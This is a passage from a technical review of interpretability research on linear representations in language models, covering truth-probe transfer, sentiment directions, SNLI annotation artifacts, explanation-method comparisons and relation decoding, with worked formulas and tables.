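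This explanation does not work for sycophancy. The results changed little when the data included only questions the model had first answered correctly, so that giving in to the user also meant giving a wrong answer. The difficulty of the questions may be part of the reason. They include university mathematics and physics, and Poulis and colleagues found that truth probes perform poorly when an answer takes several steps. Testing the probes on the same questions without the user's opinion would help to separate the effect of difficulty from that of sycophancy.

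Ying and colleagues also compared chat models with their base models. Probes trained on the non-ethical kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophancy in the base versions of both the 70B and 8B Llama models, but 0.62 (70B) and 0.59 (8B) in the chat versions. They suggest that chat training makes models represent sycophancy less like other falsehoods, and that this may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic. The evidence is only correlational, and in the Qwen models the difference appeared only with a stronger penalty on the probe's weights.

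### Why ordinary cosine similarity can mislead

Suppose two dimensions of an activation always equal each other. One probe puts all its weight on the first, w_A = (1, 0), and another puts all its weight on the second, w_B = (0, 1). Their cosine similarity is 0, but they give every text the same score because they differ by (1, −1), a direction along which the data do not vary. A sparsity penalty can easily produce this situation, since it favours probes that use only one of two redundant dimensions.

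Ying and colleagues therefore use Mahalanobis cosine similarity, which weights each direction by how much the test data vary along it:

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_AᵀΣw_B / √(w_AᵀΣw_A · w_BᵀΣw_B)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of all the activations in the test dataset. In the example, every entry of Σ is the same, and the similarity is 1. In general, w_AᵀΣw_B is the covariance of the two probes' scores, and the terms in the denominator are their variances. The measure is therefore the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test texts.

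Ying and colleagues trained a probe on each dataset and compared every pair of probes. Mahalanobis similarity explained 98% of the variance in transfer AUROC, whereas ordinary cosine similarity explained 56%. The activations have 8,192 dimensions but vary mostly along fewer than 100, so a probe's weights in the remaining dimensions hardly affect its scores and can differ between probes for no important reason. In simulations with five types of data, Mahalanobis similarity explained at least 95.7% of the variance and cosine similarity at most 55.3%.

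Ying and colleagues leave the reason for the nearly linear relationship to future work, but a simple model reproduces it. Suppose that the target dataset's own probe separates the classes so well that its scores are effectively the labels. The similarity r is then the correlation between the transferred probe's scores and the labels. If the classes are equally large and the scores in each follow a normal distribution with the same variance, then

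AUROC = Φ(√2 · r / √(1 − r²))

| r | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.61 |
| 0.4 | 0.73 |
| 0.6 | 0.86 |
| 0.8 | 0.97 |

Up to 0.8, this is almost a straight line. On this account the 0.98 is unsurprising, because the measure compares a probe with one that already has nearly the right answers. The measure also requires a probe trained on the target dataset. Researchers can use it to explain why a transfer failed, but not to predict whether a probe will work in a new domain for which they have no labels.

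Other studies confirm that ordinary cosines between probes are hard to interpret. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compares each of 150 probes with the direction along which its two classes differ. The median cosine was 0.30 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.23 for Qwen 2.5 7B. So two directions from the same data can be as far apart as many of the directions that Azizian and colleagues obtained from different tasks.

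Ordinary cosine similarity is also symmetric, but transfer between datasets may not be. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), a probe related to how a model checks its own answers scored 0.934 when transferred from MultiNLI to TriviaQA and 0.587 the other way. The Mahalanobis measure allows for this asymmetry because Σ depends on the test dataset.

Azizian and colleagues measured the transfer failures directly, so none of this casts doubt on them. Low similarity also isn't limited to logistic regression. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) used average activations to find directions for correctness and reports that the directions for different types of task are nearly perpendicular. But it estimated each direction from about fifty examples, and noise alone pushes cosines towards zero.

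### Removing directions and adding them

Ying and colleagues used concept erasure to look for directions at different levels of generality. They trained a probe on all domains, removed its direction from the activations, and repeated the process. Each of the first five directions worked well in every domain, and the first had accuracies from 0.85 to 1.00. They then removed further directions that only some domains shared, and trained probes on single domains. These probes still did well in their own domain but were close to chance in most others.

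The number of directions found by repeatedly training a probe and removing its direction does not measure how many truth representations the model has. If a probe's direction has a cosine of 0.3 with the difference between the class averages, removing it takes away only 9% of that difference's squared length, and the next probe can use the rest. The same effect explains the many accurate directions that CCS found in UnifiedQA.

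In a second experiment, they used LEACE, an erasure method that changes the activations as little as possible. After they erased one kind of truth, probes for the other kinds still worked on their own data but transferred to only some of the remaining domains. The failed transfers varied with both the erased domain and the training domain. This suggests that some directions work for several domains but not all.

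A direction that predicts truth in only one dataset could also reflect a confound, such as a pattern in how Gemini-3-Pro writes false definitions. Steering provides a partial check. Ying and colleagues added the directions to activations in Llama-8B and measured the change in the log-probability difference between the correct answer and a plausible wrong one on 1,024 factual questions. The domain-specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, which increases the ratio of the two probabilities by about 5%. The general direction lowered it by 0.07, which reduces the ratio by about 7%.

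These effects are small, and they were largest when the model already strongly favoured the correct answer. The test also gave an advantage to directions learned from facts, since the general direction was trained partly on sycophancy data and the sycophancy direction did even more harm. Ying and colleagues conclude that general directions may be good enough for monitoring but that steering seems to need specific ones. The evidence so far supports this conclusion only for factual questions.

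### How far are the results compatible?

| | Azizian and colleagues | Ying and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Text | the model's own answers | mostly written statements |
| Negative label | the model got the answer wrong | the claim is false, or the model is lying |
| Main model | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama-3.3-70B |
| Layer | last | 33 of 80, chosen for good transfer |
| Transfer between domains | good among recall tasks, mostly poor elsewhere | good among five kinds of truth, poor for two kinds of lying |
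| Joint training with the target included | slightly below the target's own probe | about equal to the best individual probe |

The difference between simple statements and a model's own answers matters because a model can identify "a triangle has four sides" as false, but it often gives a wrong answer because it lacks the right one. A probe trained on such answers may have to detect uncertainty or a faulty calculation, and there is little reason to expect these to be represented in the same way in trivia and algebra. If so, "correct" and "true" are different features. They are still somewhat related, since Bao and colleagues' probes, trained on simple statements, could filter out some wrong answers to TriviaQA.

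Model size might also explain some of the difference. In a comment on the LessWrong post *How well do truth probes generalise*, an author of "The Geometry of Truth" suggested that larger models represent more general abstractions. But Ying and colleagues found a similar pattern of transfer in the 8B model, so size is unlikely to explain most of the difference.

The two studies nearly agree on joint training. When the training data include the target domain, one direction works in almost every domain. This shows that such a direction exists, but not that anyone could find it without labels from the target domain. It doesn't even show that the domains share a representation of truth. For example, suppose truth moves activations along (1, 0) in one domain and (0, 1) in another, with no other variation. The direction (1, 1) would classify both domains perfectly, but a probe trained on one would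 perform at chance on the other. Ying and colleagues suggest that their general directions may be sums of specific ones.

Low similarity between single-task probes does not rule out a shared representation either. Suppose that the probe for task i has the direction u + c·vᵢ, where u is common to all tasks, each vᵢ belongs to one task, and all these vectors are perpendicular and of length 1. The cosine between any two probes is 1/(1 + c²), which is 0.3 for c ≈ 1.5. Averaging the probes for n tasks gives a direction whose cosine with u is 1/√(1 + c²/n):

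| Number of tasks | Cosine with the shared direction |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 |
| 6 | 0.85 |
| 40 | 0.97 |

In this model, a researcher can find the shared direction by training on enough other tasks, without data from the target task. Azizian and colleagues' failure with six tasks suggests that the shared part is weaker than the model implies for a language model's own answers, or absent between tasks as different as trivia and mathematics. Liu and colleagues trained on more than 40 datasets and had more success on unseen kinds of task. Their result is the best evidence that a shared direction can be found without target data, although the style of the false answers could explain some of their success.

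## What do SST-2 and SNLI show about sentiment and inference?

Sentiment seems to be an easier concept than truth, because judging whether Baghdad is in China requires some geography, while "awful" is negative in almost any review. The best-known evidence for a sentiment direction comes from film reviews, and researchers have since looked for sentiment in tweets, product reviews and other languages. Inference is harder because its labels describe the relation between two sentences. But in SNLI, a classifier can often predict the label from the second sentence alone.

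### A sentiment direction from templated reviews

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, started from one template: "I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE, I VERBed it. Conclusion: This movie is". They filled the gaps with positive words, such as "incredible" and "enjoyed", or negative ones, such as "horrible" and "hated". They then recorded the activations at the adjective and looked for a direction in five ways:

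- **Difference of means** and **logistic regression** use the labels.
- **K-means** sorts the activations into two clusters without labels and takes the line between their centres.
- **Principal component analysis (PCA)** takes the direction along which the activations vary most.
- **Distributed alignment search (DAS)** trains a direction so that swapping activations along it changes the model's prediction as much as possible.

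In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the five directions had cosine similarities between 0.73 and 0.99. The two methods without labels succeeded partly because of the template. A GPT model computes the activation at the adjective only from the words up to that point, and of those words only the adjective differs between reviews. The adjectives all express strong sentiment, so they probably differ mainly in sentiment. In ordinary text, many other properties vary more than sentiment does.

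Tigges and colleagues therefore tested the directions on a large collection of web pages. They took the words with the most extreme values along each direction and had GPT-4 label them. The directions classified 78% to 89% of these words correctly, but this test leaves out the neutral middle, where the great majority of words lie. In 27 examples with negation, such as "You never fail", the value at the negated word usually changed sign between the first and tenth layers. The direction therefore responds to context as well as to single words.

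The most demanding test used phrases from SST. Tigges and colleagues paired positive and negative phrases of equal length and replaced the activation's component along the direction with the one from the opposite phrase. The table shows how often this reversed the prediction of Pythia-1.4b, at the best layer for each method:

| Direction | Template reviews | SST phrases |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 100% | 53.5% |
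| Difference of means | 81.8% | 17.4% |
| Logistic regression | 86.4% | 16.8% |
| K-means | 72.7% | 14.8% |
| PCA | 72.7% | 12.3% |
| Random | 0% | 0.6% |

Every method did far better than a random direction. But except for DAS, directions that reversed at least 72% of predictions on the template reversed fewer than 18% on SST, which also consists of film reviews. This may be partly because the replacement affected only one layer, so the model could still recover the original sentiment from others.

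### Removing the direction, and the role of commas

To measure how much a model relies on the direction, Tigges and colleagues had Pythia-2.8b classify SST reviews as positive or negative. They kept only reviews that contained a comma and that the model got right, so accuracy started at 100%. Removing the DAS direction at every token and every layer lowered accuracy to 62%. Guessing would give 50%, so the model lost 38 of its 50 percentage points above chance, or 76%. Removing random directions changed the results by less than 1%.

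The model gets some sentiment directly from words such as "horrible", but some attention heads also write sentiment to neutral tokens, such as commas, full stops and the word "movie", and later heads read it from there. Removing the sentiment direction only at commas lowered accuracy by 18 points, nearly half of the total effect. Replacing the entire activation at each comma with the average comma activation lowered it by 19 points. So most of what the model takes from commas in this task seems to lie along the sentiment direction.

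Pythia-2.8b's predictions depended more on full stops, relative to the phrases before them, when more irrelevant text followed those phrases. Tigges and colleagues gave the model short stories about two people, one who loves parties and one who hates them, and had it predict how one of them would feel at a gala. They swapped the information stored at the full stops, or at the phrases before them, and compared the effects on the prediction. Swapping it at the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of swapping it at the phrases when no irrelevant text followed the phrases, and 1.15 times the effect when 22 irrelevant tokens did.

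A probe's score may depend on which token a researcher chooses, and the best choice for a short SST phrase may not suit a long IMDB review. *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too* (Di Palma, De Bellis et al., 2025) compared six ways of combining activations across tokens in Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Using the last token, as many probing studies do, was not consistently the best.

Di Palma and colleagues trained linear probes that reached about 90% accuracy on SST-2, IMDB and Rotten Tomatoes. This confirms that sentiment is linearly readable in newer models, but all three datasets contain film reviews, and two of them draw on the same collection of sentences. The researchers also trained and tested each probe within one dataset, so the scores do not measure transfer between datasets.

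### Emotions, tweets and product reviews

Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, did test transfer, with directions for eight emotions, including joy, gratitude, anger and fear, that they derived from labelled Reddit comments. They used two small Qwen2.5 models and tested the directions on SST-2 and on tweets:

| | SST-2, 0.5B model | SST-2, 3B model | Tweets, 0.5B model | Tweets, 3B model |
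|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a probe that sees only the emotion directions | 81.9% | 79.1% | 88.7% | 90.7% |
| Accuracy of a probe that sees only random directions | 63.1% | 62.0% | 53.1% | 54.2% |
| Accuracy of a probe that sees the full activation | 89.1% | 91.3% | 91.7% | 93.5% |
| Points the model loses when the emotion directions are removed | 1.5 | 4.2 | 9.3 | 9.7 |
| Extra points lost compared with a random removal of equal size | 0.66 | 0.57 | 2.39 | 1.10 |

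The first three rows show that directions learned from Reddit carry much of the sentiment information in both datasets. The last two rows concern the model's own answers. Removing the emotion directions changes activations much more than removing the same number of random directions. In the 3B model, it changes 8.1% of their squared length, compared with 0.35% for random directions. For the last row, Khan and colleagues removed only enough of the emotion component to match the random change. After they corrected for testing eight effects, only the effects on tweets remained statistically significant.

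The random baseline in Tigges and colleagues' ablation experiment, described earlier, may have been too easy to beat. Activations typically vary little along a random direction, so removing one changes them only slightly.

The effect may be weaker on SST-2 because a reviewer can call a plot thin without expressing anger or sadness, whereas Reddit comments and tweets often express how the writer feels. But Khan and colleagues caution that the samples differ in other ways. Results were also inconsistent within SST-2. With the same prompt, the 3B model was 91.0% accurate on a sample of the validation data and 81.7% on a sample of the training data. This gap might arise because the training data are mostly phrases and the validation data are whole sentences, but the 0.5B model scored about 90% on both.

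Comparing the directions themselves would have been misleading. The cosine similarity between the negative-to-positive directions for emotion and sentiment was only 0.04 to 0.23. But at the layers Khan and colleagues used, a single component accounts for more than 99% of the variance in neutral text. When they removed it from the emotion directions, the similarity rose to between 0.55 and 0.72, yet the accuracy of the emotion probes hardly changed.

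They also trained classifiers on SST-2 or tweets and tested them on 20,000 Amazon product reviews. Adding the emotion scores to a classifier that used only the model's own preference for "positive" or "negative" changed accuracy by +1.58 and +0.04 points after training on SST-2, and by +0.52 and −0.30 points after training on tweets. The emotion directions transfer to product reviews, but they add little to the model's own preference.

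### Can the same direction read sentiment and change it?

In *Nine Emotion Centroids*, Radwan (2026) used about 450 short paragraphs written to evoke eight emotions or a neutral mood. He averaged the activations for each category and found the direction along which the nine averages varied most. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this direction had an AUROC of 0.772 on SST-2, compared with 0.828 for a probe trained on SST-2 labels. That baseline seems low, since Khan and colleagues' probes on full activations had AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.97 in much smaller models.

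Removing the direction lowered sentiment accuracy by 5.5 to 37.2 points in three models. But Radwan measured this with a separate classifier trained on unaltered activations, so the drop shows that the classifier relied on the direction, not that the model would have answered differently. Adding the direction changed the sentiment of generated text in Llama and Mistral models but not in Qwen and Gemma models. Radwan attributed this contrast to differences between model families.

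Other studies make that explanation unlikely. Khan and colleagues' sentiment and adjusted emotion directions influenced Qwen2.5 more than any of 50 random directions. *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports that a direction derived from lists of positive and negative words shifts the sentiment of Gemma-3's output in 11 languages. Radwan's failures may therefore come from his particular direction or steering method.

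The best direction for reading sentiment also differs from the best one for changing it. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, studied Yelp reviews and TruthfulQA answers in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. They compared directions of the form

w_λ ∝ (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻)

where Σ_W is the covariance within the two classes and I is the identity matrix. When λ is very large, this is difference of means. As λ shrinks, the direction tilts away from other features that vary in the data, like Marks and Tegmark's corrected probe. Sadeghi and Becker compared steering effects at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text equally.

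For both concepts in all three models, the best steering direction was closer to difference of means than the best probe was. This fits the earlier example, where logistic regression classified a dataset better but difference of means pointed along the concept itself. For sentiment, an intermediate direction steered 27% to 56% more strongly than difference of means, but this advantage shrank or disappeared when the texts used for probing and steering matched. The best steering direction therefore depends on the texts as well as the concept.

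### Tone, emotion words and languages

In *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested how much of sentiment a single direction in activation space captures. They had GPT-4o write positive and negative versions of 221 events, such as a restaurant changing a reservation, in four tones and for four audiences. For each pair, they subtracted the negative version's activation from the positive version's. The average difference on unseen events had a cosine similarity of 0.95 to 0.98 with a shared direction learned from other events.

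For individual pairs, however, the shared direction accounted for only 17% to 30% of the squared length of the difference. The two results are compatible because averaging cancels whatever differs between pairs. If the share is 17% and the remainders are unrelated, averaging 33 pairs gives a cosine of about 0.93. Tone and intended audience could be read from the remainder, so it was not all noise. Du and colleagues used it to change the tone of Llama's output while keeping the requested sentiment in 98.7% of cases.

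Film reviews are full of explicit emotion words, which may also limit what SST-2 can show about sentiment. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) compares text rich in such words with clinical vignettes that convey emotion only through the situation. Without the words, probes still detected the presence of emotion almost perfectly, but they were 1.1 to 6.7 points worse at identifying which of eight emotions it was. Probes also transferred better from the vignettes to the word-rich text than in the other direction, by about 11 points in a 1B Llama model and by 1.5 to 3.6 points in larger models. Training on text with fewer obvious cues seems to produce a more general probe.

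In *Emotions Where Art Thou*, Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025) reported similar emotion subspaces in LLaMA 3.1 across eight human-written datasets and several languages. They excluded datasets that had only positive and negative labels or star ratings because they considered those labels too coarse, a criterion that would rule out SST-2 and IMDB. *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* reports that word lists in several languages worked better than an English list for steering sentiment in less widely used languages.

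The evidence that models represent sentiment linearly therefore extends well beyond film reviews. There is much less evidence that they use the same direction everywhere, because most of the later studies derive new directions from new texts, and none measures the original film-review direction across all these kinds of text.

### How SNLI's hypotheses reveal their labels

*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) describes efficient ways SNLI's crowd workers found to write a hypothesis for each label. For entailment, they often replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal", or an exact number with "some" or "at least". For neutral, they added a reason or purpose. For contradiction, they used negation or an incompatible activity, such as sleeping, which is incompatible with almost anything else a photograph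 might show. The instructions may have encouraged these patterns, since their sample answers included "animals outdoors" and "to catch a stick".

Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the words and two-word sequences of the hypotheses, without showing it the premises:

| Test set | Most common label | Hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% |
| MultiNLI, familiar genres | 35.4% | 53.9% |
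| MultiNLI, new genres | 35.2% | 52.3% |

Poliak and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same kind of test on ten inference datasets. On six of them, a model that saw only the hypothesis clearly beat a baseline that always guessed the most common label.

No single word explains these scores. Each of the five words most characteristic of contradiction in SNLI appears in at most 3.2% of contradictions. Hypothesis length also helps predict the label, since the median neutral hypothesis has 9 tokens, while 60% of entailed ones have 7 or fewer. A researcher who balances the dataset for "not" will therefore leave many other clues in place.

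Gururangan and colleagues then split the test set into "easy" pairs, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" pairs, which it got wrong. The best of three inference models given both premise and hypothesis was 93.4% accurate on SNLI's easy pairs and 72.7% on its hard ones. They concluded that such models rely heavily on clues in the hypothesis. But a model that used only the classifier's clues in the same way would get every hard pair wrong, so the best model must also have made considerable use of the premise.

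Filtering doesn't easily solve the problem, because deleting every contradiction that contains "no" makes the word a sign of the other two labels. *HypoNLI* (2020) explores two alternatives: sampling fewer examples with revealing patterns, and adversarial training, which penalises a model for relying on those patterns.

### What might a probe for contradiction detect?

One SNLI premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks on a loading dock. The contradictory hypothesis is "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks." A probe could label this pair correctly by comparing the two sentences or by detecting the word "not". Simplified versions of the pair can separate these possibilities:

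| Premise | Hypothesis | Contradiction? | A probe that detects "not" |
|---|---|---|---|
| She is selling sticks. | She is not taking money for them. | yes | right |
| She is selling sticks. | She is taking money for them. | no | right |
| She is giving sticks away. | She is not taking money for them. | no | wrong |
| She is giving sticks away. | She is taking money for them. | yes | wrong |

Let s be +1 if she is selling the sticks and −1 if she is giving them away, and let n be +1 if the hypothesis contains "not" and −1 if it doesn't. The sentences contradict each other exactly when s·n = +1. As with the colour of an Othello disc, no weighted sum of s and n reproduces this product. A linear probe can classify all four pairs only if the model has combined the two sentences into a feature that tracks their relation. A probe can do well on SNLI without that feature because negation there usually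 accompanies contradiction.

The hypothesis-only results come from classifiers trained on text, not activations, but they provide a baseline for judging a probe. Suppose a probe on SNLI is 80% accurate. That is 70% of the way to a perfect score from the accuracy of always guessing the most common label, but only 39% of the way from the accuracy of the hypothesis-only classifier. A researcher could get a better-matched baseline by giving the model only the hypotheses and training the same kind of probe on those activations, since a language model may pick up clues that a simple word classifier misses.

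Concept erasure needs similar care, because Kumar and colleagues found that it can also damage a correlated concept. If a researcher erases a "contradiction" direction learned from SNLI and the model gets worse at inference, the cause may be lost information about negation rather than about contradiction. Testing the model on negated sentences in a task without inference would help distinguish the two explanations.

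### Explanation methods ranked on SST-2 and e-SNLI

Before directions became a popular subject, much interpretability research on these datasets tried to identify the words behind a classifier's decision. Around 2020, researchers compared these methods on models like BERT, fine-tuned for a single task. The comparisons are now mainly of historical interest, and their rankings of the methods depended partly on choices that had little to do with the model.

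The simplest method, leave-one-out, deletes a word and measures how far the classifier's output changes. Because deletion can leave an ungrammatical sentence, a method called input marginalisation replaces the word with BERT's suggestions and averages the outputs, weighted by BERT's probabilities. Its developers reported that it was more accurate than leave-one-out. Pham and colleagues reproduced this result and then changed the test. Both versions of the test remove the highest-ranked words and record the classifier's remaining confidence, so lower scores are better:

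| Dataset | How the test removes words | Input marginalisation | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | replaces them using BERT | 0.492 | 0.507 |
| SST-2 | deletes them | 0.473 | 0.424 |
| e-SNLI | replaces them using BERT | 0.282 | 0.333 |
| e-SNLI | deletes them | 0.391 | 0.251 |

Each method had the best score when the test removed words the same way the method did. When Pham and colleagues instead retrained the classifier on texts without the highest-ranked words, input marginalisation was never significantly better.

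They also found that the method gives words in familiar phrases scores near zero, however much the classifier relies on them. In the SST review that calls a film "a good stepping stone", BERT predicts "stepping" with a probability of 0.98. If the classifier's output is 0.9 with this word and 0.3 with any other, the average weighted by BERT's probabilities is 0.98 × 0.9 + 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.888. This is almost the same as the original output, so the method gives "stepping" almost no importance.

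*Order in the Court* examines whether explanation methods agree with each other. For each text, it compares two methods' rankings of the words using Kendall's τ:

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

Here C is the number of word pairs that both methods put in the same order and D is the number they put in opposite orders, ignoring ties. A value of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. These are the values for Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, which both compare a text with a blank input:

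| Dataset | LSTM, an older type of network | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.87 | 0.05 |
| IMDB | 0.73 | 0.14 |
| MultiNLI | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| SNLI | 0.25 | 0.10 |

On SST-2, the two methods order about 93% of word pairs the same way for the LSTM but only about 52% for DistilBERT. These are the highest agreement for the LSTM and the lowest for DistilBERT across the four datasets, so agreement depends on the model as well as the dataset. Agreement is also not a good measure of quality, because different rankings may be equally faithful to a model, and two methods can make the same mistake.

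The paper instead recommends testing specific properties separately, as *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* does. Its tests include how well explanations agree with the words people marked and how much accuracy falls when the highest-ranked words are masked. Gradient-based methods, which measure how sensitive the output is to each word, did best overall on e-SNLI, film reviews and tweets.

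More recent work on sentiment has largely moved from ranking words to intervening on activations, as Tigges and colleagues and Khan and colleagues did. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (Kancharla, 2026) still takes the older approach. It compares three explanation methods on one DistilBERT model, using only SST-2, and judges Integrated Gradients the most reliable partly because it highlights words such as "wonderful". A method can meet that criterion by highlighting the words a reader expects, even if the classifier relied on something else.

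## Which concepts prove linear when more kinds are tested?

The studies of truth, sentiment and inference each examine one concept across many texts. Other studies apply one method to many concepts and usually find that some are linear and some are not. Establishing why a concept fails the test is harder. The concept may be rare in the model's training data, a single direction may be unable to capture its shape, or the dataset may be badly built.

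### Word analogies

The earliest evidence comes from word vectors, which give every word one fixed list of numbers. To answer "a is to b as c is to what?", researchers look for the word, other than a, b and c themselves, whose vector has the highest cosine similarity with

c − a + b

Solving analogies by vector arithmetic works if the difference between the two words' vectors is roughly the same for every pair in a relation, so a high score suggests that the relation has a direction. GloVe scores much lower on the BATS collection than on a standard analogy test, which raises the question of which relations failed.

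Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016), in *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings*, built BATS because the standard Google test covers few relations and covers them unevenly. Two categories about countries and their capitals make up 57% of the Google test's questions about meaning. BATS has 40 relations with 50 word pairs each, divided equally among four types. GloVe vectors that Gladkova and colleagues trained scored 80.4% on the Google test and 28.5% on BATS.

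For a second set of vectors, based on counts of which words occur near each other, they list the accuracy for every relation. The pattern of easy and hard relations was much the same as for GloVe:

| Type | Average of ten relations | Best relation | Worst relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | 45% | student : students, follow : following (both 71%) | following : follows (20%) |
| Word formation | 10% | create : recreate (24%) | life : lifeless (0%) |
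| Dictionary relations | 11% | up : down (33%) | player : team (0%) |
| Encyclopedic facts | 20% | Athens : Greece (77%) | fox : den (0%) |

Without the capitals, the average for encyclopedic facts drops to 13%. Synonyms, parts and wholes, and the names of young animals all scored badly. So Google's test gave heavy weight to capitals, the factual relation that works best.

A relation may still be linear when the method gives a wrong answer. The method has to pick one word from a vocabulary of about 300,000, and a near miss counts as a failure. Given "cherry is to red as potato is to what?", the count-based vectors tended to produce "potatoes" instead of "brown". Adding a fixed vector is also a very restricted kind of linear function, since it moves every word by the same amount in the same direction.

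### Factual relations in language models

Hernandez, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested a more flexible function. For a prompt such as "Miles Davis plays the", let s be the activation at the end of the name in a middle layer, and let o be the final activation, from which the model predicts "trumpet". They approximated everything the model does in between by

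o ≈ βWs + b

A word analogy is the special case in which βW leaves s unchanged, so the only change comes from adding b. To find W, they took eight examples of a relation, calculated how much each number in o changes when each number in s changes slightly, and averaged the resulting matrices. The average is too small, so β scales it up.

They measured success in two ways, faithfulness and causality. Faithfulness is how often the map predicts the same first token as the full model for new subjects. To test causality, they ran the map backwards to find the change in s that should turn "trumpet" into "guitar", made that change, and checked whether the model's answer changed.

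The dataset's 47 relations cover facts, common sense, grammar and stereotypes. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, the maps reached over 60% faithfulness for almost half of them. Adding a fixed vector did much worse, so the matrix W is necessary. Results varied widely even among factual relations. The map worked for over 80% of countries when the relation was their largest city, but for under 30% of stars when it was their constellation. For companies and their CEOs, no linear method exceeded 6% faithfulness, although GPT-J could name the CEOs of 69 companies.

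GPT-J clearly has the information about these CEOs, so this looks like a real failure of linearity. Hernandez and colleagues noticed that the worst results came from relations whose answers are people or companies, and suggested that a model may not be able to encode so many possible answers linearly in one layer. The number of possible answers also affects how hard the test is, because guessing is right half the time when a relation has two equally common answers but almost never for CEOs.

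For relations that have a good map, the map can recover facts that the model's output gets wrong. In 11,891 prompts, Hernandez and colleagues repeated a falsehood to GPT-J, for example that the capital of England is Oslo, before asking for the answer. GPT-J's top prediction was correct for 2% of the prompts, while applying the relation's map to the activations gave the correct answer for 54%.

The failures may partly reflect the small number of examples. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) trains probes directly on many more examples per relation. It scores them by mean reciprocal rank over the whole vocabulary, which gives 1 when the correct answer ranks first, 1/2 when it ranks second, 1/3 when it ranks third, and so on, then averages these values. At the best layer, the score was 0.69 for facts about people and 0.58 for facts about companies. These probes predict a fixed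 vector for the answer's token, for which Hernandez and colleagues had reported no linear encoding. But the company score covers the whole category, so it doesn't show that the CEO relation is linear.

The form of the linear function also matters for grammar. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) reports that, for relations between word forms in GPT-J and Llama-7b, multiplying by a matrix W works nearly as well as the full map, which also adds a vector b. Word analogies add a fixed vector without multiplying, so a researcher who tested only for such an offset could miss a relation that a matrix captures well.

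### How often the model has seen the facts

Country–city and company–CEO pairs differ in how often they appear in print. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, tested whether this explains the difference in linearity. They used the factual relations from the same dataset, except the one between landmarks and continents, because 74% of its answers were Antarctica.

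For two OLMo models, whose training data are public, they counted how often the subject and object of each fact occurred in the same training sequence. They searched about 2 trillion tokens for some 10,000 terms. For GPT-J, they counted occurrences in the same document. They then estimated the maps using Hernandez and colleagues' method, and repeated this for eight versions of each OLMo model saved at different points in training.

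Causality had a correlation of 0.82 with the average number of times a relation's subjects and objects had occurred together. The correlations with the frequency of the subject alone (0.66) and the object alone (0.59) were weaker. Above a certain frequency, average causality exceeded 0.9, which Merullo and colleagues call nearly perfectly linear:

| Model | Average co-occurrences per pair |
|---|---|
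| OLMo-7B | about 1,000 |
| GPT-J (6B) | about 2,000 |
| OLMo-1B | about 4,000 |

The threshold did not depend on the stage of training, and a relation that passed it early already had a good map. The smaller model needed more exposure, but Merullo and colleagues caution that three models are too few to establish that model size matters.

Frequency also improves accuracy, but the star–constellation relation suggests that the map can fail even when the model knows the facts. OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars when given five examples, but causality was only 44%. These pairs had occurred together about 21 times on average. Products and the companies that make them showed a similar gap. For foods and their countries of origin, causality at one point in training was 65% while accuracy was only 42%, so a usable map can also form before the model reliably knows the facts.

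Merullo and colleagues also trained a regression model to estimate how often a term appears in the training data from the quality of the maps. After training on OLMo, its estimates were within a factor of ten of the true count for 65% of objects in GPT-J's data, compared with 42% for a version that used only the language model's accuracy and its probability for the correct answer. Individual estimates can be far off. "Princess Diana" occurs 27,094 times, but the estimate was 5,826 when the subject was Prince William and 131 when it was Prince Harry.

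The evidence is correlational, since nobody retrained a model with more sentences about a rare subject such as constellations. Frequent relations may differ from rare ones in other ways, such as having fewer possible answers. Still, researchers often probe models with well-known facts, such as Marks and Tegmark's statements about large cities. If models encode well-known facts most linearly, as the evidence suggests, these datasets will make linearity look more common than it is.

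### Parts, circles and spirals

Frequency is unlikely to explain every failure. In a study listed by Lee and colleagues, Park and colleagues looked for linear relations in the last layer of LLaMA-2-7B. They found directions for gender, translation, plurals, word forms and countries' capitals, but not for parts and wholes. The count-based word vectors in BATS also scored only 3% on part–whole pairs such as "car" and "engine".

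A plausible reason is that these pairs have little in common. The step from "France" to "Paris" resembles the step from "Japan" to "Tokyo" because both lead from a country to a city. The step from "car" to "engine" needn't resemble the step from "tree" to "leaf", even though both lead from a whole to a part. A single feature that covers all such pairs may not be useful to a model.

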